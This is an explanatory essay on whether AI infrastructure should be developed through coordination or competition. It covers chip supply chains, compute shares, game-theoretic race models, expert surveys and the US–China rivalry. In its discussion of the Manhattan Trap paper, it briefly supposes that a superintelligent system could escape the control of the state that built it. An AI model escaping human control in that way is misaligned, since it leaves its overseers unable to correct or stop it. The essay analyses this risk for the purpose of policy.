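# Coordinated and competitive development of transformative AI infrastructure, and the stability of institutions

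## What would be coordinated, and what does institutional stability mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. AI infrastructure consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the electricity that runs them and the models trained on them. A few companies and states control most of it. Under competitive development, each of them decides, under pressure from rivals, how fast to build, who gets access and how to use the gains. Under coordinated development, several of them accept common rules on these matters, by agreement, by law or through a shared institution.

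The choice between coordinated and competitive development affects politics as well as technology. The first Industrial Revolution moved workers off the land, created new classes with new political demands and changed which states could win wars. If AI has effects on that scale, governments, courts and alliances will have to cope with them. How fast the effects come and who controls the technology will depend partly on how developers and states manage the build-up of AI infrastructure.

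### The supply chain and who controls it

Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales and data-centre capacity from public records, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

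Most AI chip designers have no factories and send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor beside it. The main exception is Huawei, which made roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. It turned to separate manufacturers after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

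A dominant supplier is not always the bottleneck. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, yet Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the advanced logic dies (the parts that compute) produced for 2025. The same four companies used more than 90% of both the high-bandwidth memory and the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins memory and logic. Memory and packaging therefore limited how quickly AI chips could reach the market that year. Lithography machines matter over a longer period, because a newcomer without them cannot easily build a rival factory.

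Finished chips go into data centres, the largest of which go from empty land to operation in under two years. Electricity supply is often the cause of delays. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt site. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical US site about $543 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. They acknowledge that the exact sums rest on many contestable assumptions, but the greater cost of delay explains why companies pay heavily for speed.

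Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest operating sites by IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware. The table also includes Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, using data from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A separate Epoch AI dataset lists the owners and users of the American sites.

| Site | Operating IT power | Owner | Users |
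|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | about 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | about 946 MW | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | about 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | about 170 MW | Huawei | probably various |

The order at the top is uncertain. About one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, and the gap between New Carlisle and Colossus 2 is much smaller than that. Colossus 2 is ahead in computing capacity, which can give a different order than power does because chips differ in computation per watt.

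The companies that train AI models often don't own the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute (computing power, counted in chips) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent from cloud companies instead. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which trains competing models.

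To train a model, a developer runs data through it for weeks and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The few companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's records, puts the largest known training run at about 940 septillion operations (9.4 × 10²⁶), for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The seven models with the highest estimated totals all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models on record have no estimate, including many recent leading ones, so a company missing from this list may still be a frontier developer.

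Deployment, when a trained model is made available to users, is harder to control than training. Many more companies take part, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a rule that covered only their training runs would not cover most of the world's AI chips. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can reliably recall downloaded copies.

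No single bloc controls the whole AI supply chain. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each layer. It rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and the two sides as equal in AI models. Each side can therefore withhold something the other needs, which gives both leverage and a reason to bargain.

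### How much compute, and how fast it grows

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has also grown faster than total sales, doubling every seven months since August 2024. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, an agreement that took three years to negotiate would come into force when quarterly sales of computing power were about sixteen times what they were when negotiations began.

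Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the buildings with heavy cooling equipment, since only those could plausibly house AI chips, and worked out from the cooling units how much power the hardware could draw. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to infer that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100.

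That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and even the top of the interval would be only about an eighth. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so using either of them instead would give a similar result. The shortage is more of chips than of power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Horinger should reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but by then the largest American sites should be several times their present size.

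A country can lead in compute without leading in AI. If Goujon and colleagues are right that Chinese and Western models are at parity, China got there with a fraction of the hardware, by using better methods, borrowing techniques or concentrating more of its chips on a few projects. Many proposals for coordination start from compute because it is the easiest part of the race to measure.

### Pace, access and gains

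Developers and states could coordinate on three separate things. One is pace, the rate at which the capabilities of the most advanced models grow. Pacing means deliberately limiting that rate without stopping development. It might work through caps on the size of training runs, the number of chips in one place, or the use of AI to do AI research. The Carnegie model gives an estimate of what a company loses by slowing down alone. A year's delay reduces the value of a site by more than 5%, before counting customers lost to a rival with a better AI model.

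Access means who may buy chips, rent computing time, use a model or download it. The gains are the profits, tax revenue, cheaper services and military advantages that follow. Agreement on one of these does not bring agreement on the others. Two states could cap their largest training runs and still compete for customers. A company could sell cheap access worldwide and keep the profits. A government could tax those profits heavily without regulating the speed of development.

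The three also involve different parts of the supply chain. Limits on pace are easiest to apply to chips and large data centres, because developers need them for training runs and few suppliers provide them. Gains appear much further down the chain, in the accounts of cloud companies and businesses that use AI, and in wages. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, makes a related distinction between countries that use AI, such as Spain and Chile, and countries that control the finance, infrastructure and standards behind it. Countries in the first group may have wide access but little say over pace or profit. Herrera does not test this conceptual framework against data, but the ownership figures above fit it well enough.

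### From open rivalry to a joint project

Arrangements for developing AI range from open rivalry to a single joint project. In open rivalry, each party decides for itself, and only the market, public opinion and fear of retaliation restrain it. Voluntary standards add shared promises, such as the one sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. A company that breaks such a promise suffers little beyond damage to its reputation.

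Law adds penalties, as in the European Union's AI Act, which lets regulators fine companies that sell in Europe, wherever their headquarters are. But a developer can stay out of a market, and no parliament can legislate for a rival great power. A treaty can cover rival powers, but no world police force would enforce it, so each party has to be able to see whether the others comply and to respond if they do not. A joint project would go furthest, with the parties building the most advanced systems together, much as European states have pooled their particle physics research at CERN since 1954.

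Moving along this range takes more than political will, because each step requires the parties to give up more freedom of action and to trust a larger body. Cartels and military alliances also coordinate, so the range does not measure goodwill.

Real arrangements combine coordination and competition. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a compute coalition of democracies to outcompete authoritarian states. Its members would speed up permits for one another's data centres, share an industrial policy for critical minerals, do safety research together and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the aim is to shift relative progress, not to accelerate the build-up overall, though China might well see little difference and build faster in response. Companies in the United States also compete to sell models while renting one another's data centres and following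 the same laws. A claim that "coordination" is safer or "competition" more innovative means little unless it specifies who is involved and what the rules cover.

### What institutional stability means

Institutions are the lasting rules and organisations through which people settle disputes and make joint decisions. They include courts, elections, central banks and property law, as well as treaties and alliances between states. Institutional stability is their ability to keep working, stay accepted and correct errors under strain.

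Stability is different from lack of change. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and it stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. The country had no free press to report the hunger early and no election to remove those responsible. In the century after 1832, Britain went from a parliament of landowners to votes for nearly all adults, through acts of that same parliament. Britain changed more than North Korea, but by the definition above it was far more stable.

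Three accounts from political science and economics explain where this capacity comes from. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Samuel Huntington argued that disorder follows when economic and social change brings new groups into politics faster than parties, legislatures and civil services can absorb their demands. He cared more about how effectively a state governs than about its form of government, and ranked the Soviet Union with Britain and the United States in effectiveness.

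*Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, contrasts closed orders with open ones. In a closed order, a ruling coalition reserves privileges for its members, who keep the peace because they would lose income by fighting. The peace lasts until a shift in their relative strength upsets this bargain. In an open order, anyone who meets general rules can start a firm or a political party, and competition among these organisations helps society try many solutions to a new problem and drop the bad ones.

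Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty depends on a balance between a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society organised enough to restrain it. A state becomes despotic when it is much stronger than society, and when it is much weaker, nobody can keep order or provide public services.

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 makes Huntington's high rating of it look less justified and favours the other two accounts. China is harder for those two to explain, because its ruling party reversed much of its economic policy after 1978 without opening the political system. Closed orders can therefore correct some errors, at least when the leadership wants to, but they are worse at correcting the leadership's own errors.

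Any way of developing AI can be judged by four tests. The first is whether it makes war between states more or less likely, including an attack on a chip factory or data centre. The second, Huntington's concern, is whether laws, schools, labour markets and welfare systems can adapt fast enough to the change that reaches them. The third, which comes from the other two accounts, is whether power stays dispersed, so that no company, government or faction can use AI to escape the control of everyone else. The fourth is reversibility, or whether people can still undo a mistake once they discover it. Herrera's warning applies to this last test: if rules arrive late, early choices may already be built into infrastructure, habits and markets.

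A policy can pass one test and fail another. A single joint project might reduce rivalry between states but also put the most powerful technology of the day under one management. Releasing an open-weight model spreads power widely but is close to irreversible.

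## Does competition make developers take more risk than they want to?

Many arguments for coordinated development start from the claim that rivalry pushes developers to accept risks they would otherwise avoid. The claim is plausible, because safety testing takes time and delay costs money. But a developer without rivals might also hurry, to earn income sooner or because it thinks the danger is small. Formal models can show when rivalry adds to the risk. It is harder to establish whether rivalry does so in practice, and there is little evidence.

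### A race between two teams

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

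Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning that way is just under s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

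s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues give this level as Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower then gets 0.2 whether it undercuts the leader's safety (0.4 − 0.2) or stays back (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with safety just below 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 for staying back. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety and the risk disappears. A lead of 0.5 would have the same effect with enmity still at 0.5.

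Both teams in this race would do better if both chose complete safety. The same team would still win, but the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. They take more risk than either wants because neither can count on the other to be careful.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all of the danger comes from competition because speed has no value except for beating a rival, so a team on its own would always choose complete safety. Real companies also earn money sooner by moving faster, and in the Carnegie model delay was costly even when no customers were lost to a rival. A monopolist would therefore probably accept some risk, and only the risk beyond that would be due to competition.

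Competition can also add risk even if every developer follows its own safety rules. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that faster development leaves researchers less time with systems at each level of capability before more capable ones arrive. Researchers can therefore expect to have made less progress on safety by the time systems reach any given level.

### More teams and more information

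Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk for any number of teams under three assumptions about what the teams know. For maximum enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

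Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team, which tends to shrink as more teams enter. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more entrants. At enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

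More surprisingly, teams that know nothing about their own position are the most careful, because they can't tell whether sacrificing safety would change the result or only endanger a project that would have won anyway. Teams that know they have a close rival don't have that doubt, so they are less careful. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can be hazardous, which complicates the case for developers being more open.

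This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a state's probability of winning instead rises with its lead. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises that probability. If decisiveness is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of victory. As decisiveness becomes very large, the paper's results match the formula derived above.

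Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety then improves a state's odds of winning by more. Public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races it reduced risk, because states that learned they were far apart competed less. They also found more risk when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

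Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of how information about a rival can speed up or slow down development. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project that had fallen behind schedule. In the missile race, the United States built quickly because it overestimated the Soviet programme. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that build-up. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do not test it.

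### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken

Political arguments about AI often use simpler games, in which two players each decide whether to race or hold back. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
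| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. They face what game theorists call a commitment problem, in which neither can credibly promise to hold back because it would gain by breaking the promise.

Racing might also cause a catastrophe that would reduce both states' payoffs to zero. If the chance of this is 50%, whether one state races or both do, every expected payoff except those for mutual restraint falls by half. The game then becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story about hunters who need one another to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

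| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

A state in this position wants to do whatever the other does, whether that is holding back or racing. It is stable for both to hold back and for both to race, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too.

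The third game, chicken, arises if two racers are much more dangerous than one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a single racer and 60% with two.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 3.6 |
| **A races** | 3.6, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Here a state does best to give way if its rival races. Each state wants the other to give way, so each has a reason to make its own decision to race look irreversible. If both succeed, they get the worst result in the table.

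The three tables are based on the same interests and differ only in the probability of catastrophe. With these payoffs, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile once the risk from a lone racer reaches 25%, since a 75% chance of a payoff of 4 is worth 3. If the catastrophe were worth −12 to each state instead of 0, the threshold would be about 6%. Two governments with identical interests can therefore believe they are playing different games if they disagree about the danger. One that puts the risk at 1% will expect its rival to cheat, while one that puts it at 50% will mainly want reassurance that its rival is holding back.

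A prisoner's dilemma can be harder to escape with more than two players. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a preliminary working paper, defines the many-player version by two conditions: each player does better by racing whatever the others do, and everyone would be better off if all held back. When there are many developers, one developer's restraint reduces the total risk by less, while its own gain from racing may be just as large. Dasdan argues that AI development meets these conditions if certain inequalities between the payoffs hold, but he relies on judgement rather than measurement to assess them. He also notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis treated the security dilemma, in which one state's steps for its own safety make others less safe, as a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

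Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that professional norms and shared standards may be enough where the players mainly need to coordinate their expectations, but that in a prisoner's dilemma states or international bodies have to add rewards and penalties. They doubt that self-regulation by researchers and companies will be enough for AI, because they expect states to use it to compete for military and economic power. They also found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

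### When restraint serves a state's own interest

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from two assumptions made by those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these same assumptions make the race self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its security might attack first. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have a similar advantage over their fellow citizens.

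In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their argument requires that a state racing alone gets 2 and a state holding back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold is low because the payoff when both hold back is large, and they chose that payoff for illustration rather than estimating it.

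They also describe a case that goes the other way. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman reply that each side would still stop if it were confident that the other had stopped. That holds only if the dangers of building superintelligence outweigh the gains of being the only one to have it. Their argument also applies only weakly to states that compete for ordinary economic or military advantages, and Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

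*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a more explicit calculation. In its model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to put safety first. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there before its rival, but if that state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. That figure is loosely based on expert surveys. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms both states by C.

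Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that a disaster could be no worse than seeing the most hated rival win. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit, so C can exceed everything a state could gain by winning. For two equally capable states, with the whole prize going to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

| Cost of catastrophe, relative to the value of a safe win | Stable outcome |
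|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

In the middle range, the states are in a stag hunt. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers the thresholds, because speeding up then does less to help a state win.

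In an unequal contest, the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. If one state leads by 0.2 in the same model, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above that range, the weaker state also prefers to pause.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states make many moves, may disagree about the danger and face pressures at home. They also argue that concern about uncontrolled AI has been rising, citing public letters, polls and government action since 2023. This argument is weaker because President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be developed safely, although this does not affect the algebra.

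*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that want only profit and respond to each other over time. Each can change its development speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a company developing at full speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk depends on how far that company is ahead of safety research, so a pause reduces the risk only gradually, as safety research catches up.

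When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither company wants to depart from. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high risk, only pacing is. These results apply to equilibria in which each company responds only to the current state of capabilities and safety research.

Suppose that racing together would raise two companies' profits by 10% a year, safety research moves at half of racing speed, and the yearly risk is constant once capabilities outrun safety. If the companies start level with each other and with safety research, they would earn more by both slowing to the pace of safety research once the risk passed 5% a year. That is not enough to make them slow down, because either company could still gain by pulling ahead. Pacing becomes stable when the danger and the prospect of a rival catching up make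 a lead less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore supports pacing in their model, whereas it often increases risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other later. AI companies watch and respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model seems closer to their situation. It leaves out some things, including any direct cost of development and any harm from a disaster beyond lost profit. Companies that cared about the wider harm would find pacing easier to sustain.

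### What experts, experiments and companies suggest

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest recent survey on these questions, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated severity only for risks within their expertise, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm.

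On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments continued as before (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). They rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance at about 7% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. That was one of the largest reductions for any risk, which may mean the experts think racing is comparatively easy to moderate. Saeri and colleagues say it may also just reflect the high starting point.

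The survey counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also financial losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues did not say what the pragmatic efforts were, so participants may have imagined different policies. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The definition shown to participants also included the claim that competition increases the risk of unsafe releases. The survey therefore measures how serious experts think the problem is and cannot establish whether competition causes unsafe development.

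Direct experiments are rare. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

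The data did not support the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' results on a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high in the baseline case of the fullest model.

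The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Participants who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Every participant was also in a race, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. Each player risked only their own setback, whereas the main worry about advanced AI is a disaster that affects everyone. The results do fit the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, which would help keep a race going once it had begun.

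Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, and the statement drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

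Between those events, in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing across the industry. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. A company that refuses to stop alone but would slow down alongside others is behaving as the race models predict. But a company that wanted to keep growing and expected no general agreement might act the same way.

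These public statements also don't establish whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In both games, everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint race. The difference would appear only after an agreement, when a company that was sure its rivals had slowed down would have to choose whether to do the same. Competition can also push companies toward safety, since some customers will pay for reliability.

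### Is there a race between the United States and China?

American developers compete with one another for customers, staff and computing power. It is less certain that the American and Chinese governments are racing to build superintelligence, because two countries can compete over chips, exports and military uses of AI without either government making superintelligence its goal.

Much of the evidence on the American side comes from what officials say. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks. They also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think a narrative has taken hold in the United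 States that the race is already under way. One paper they cite on this, *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2026), treats technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. The companies have an interest in this narrative because fear of China helps them argue against regulation and for faster building permits.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Published Chinese policy gives this view some support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government can pursue these adoption targets with good, cheap models, even if they are not the most capable in the world.

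Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and critics of a moratorium cite it as proof that China would not stop. The roadmap is good evidence of Alibaba's aims but weaker evidence of the Chinese government's, although Beijing could adopt the same aim later and has considerable power over its companies. Military programmes may also be secret, so published plans can't rule out a state project.

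If compute decides the outcome, China's small share of the world's AI compute gives the United States a long lead, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues implies that the United States could be much more cautious. But Goujon and colleagues rate the two sides as equal in AI models. If they are right, the race is close, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. American officials who stress how close China is are therefore also describing the conditions in which racing would be riskiest.

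Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned the comparison between AI development and an arms race in a May 2023 article for *Time*. In an ordinary arms race, the side that builds faster gains some security over the slower side. With advanced AI, she argued, going faster might ruin everyone, including the country in front. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach the treasure by walking carefully, but someone may start to run for fear that others will, and the ice may break under all of them.

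Her objection is strong if the danger from uncontrolled AI is large and shared. Someone who thinks the danger is small, and who fears Chinese dominance more, will still see a reason to race. The two sides disagree more about the probability of disaster, which nobody has been able to measure, than about game theory.

Belief in a race can also help to create one. In a stag hunt, a state that wrongly expects its rival to race will race itself, which gives the rival good reason to follow. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies risk conflict and endanger progress towards a global framework for AI safety. It is hard to tell how much of China's effort is a response to American policy, since China might have pursued the same technology anyway. But if Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing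 to superintelligence, the United States still has time to avoid provoking it to start.

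## What is the case for competitive development?

The race models include the risks that developers take to get ahead of one another, but leave out most of what people value in competition, such as new discoveries and a choice of suppliers. Defenders of competitive development make five main arguments. Some apply to almost any agreement to slow down, while others apply only to putting one body in charge.

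### Nobody knows in advance what will work

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner can collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is spread among people who each know their own machines, customers and local conditions. Prices let people act on knowledge that others hold. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

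Applied to AI, the argument assumes that nobody can tell beforehand which designs and uses will be best, and that people find out mainly by trying many and abandoning the failures. Electricity is a good precedent. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came after factory owners rearranged whole factories around production lines, which took experiments across many industries.

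The history of AI research fits the argument less well. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades, although no planner told them to. Decentralisation let a few groups keep working on them, but everyone else still concentrated on the popular ideas of the time.

The best reply to Hayek's argument is that prices leave out harms that nobody has to pay for. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that markets fail to account for harms such as factory smoke, and he did not object to general rules against them. An AI disaster that affected everyone would be the same kind of harm. A cap on the size of training runs would also leave developers free to choose what to build, so a regulator would not need to know which design was best. But it would need to know roughly how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous, and nobody knows that yet.

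### Rivals can restrain one another

When one body makes all the decisions, its mistakes apply everywhere. Columbus found a backer in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. But when the Chinese court ended the voyages of the world's largest fleet in the 1430s, no rival court could continue them. The argument depends on the assumptions that anyone in charge of AI may be mistaken or too ambitious, and that rivals have the means to resist.

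Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relied on this argument in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He says people disagree about what makes a good life, so each person should be able to direct superintelligence, and the choice should not be left to a few experts or to the AI itself. He also thinks it is unsafe to concentrate power and hope that whoever holds it will be benevolent.

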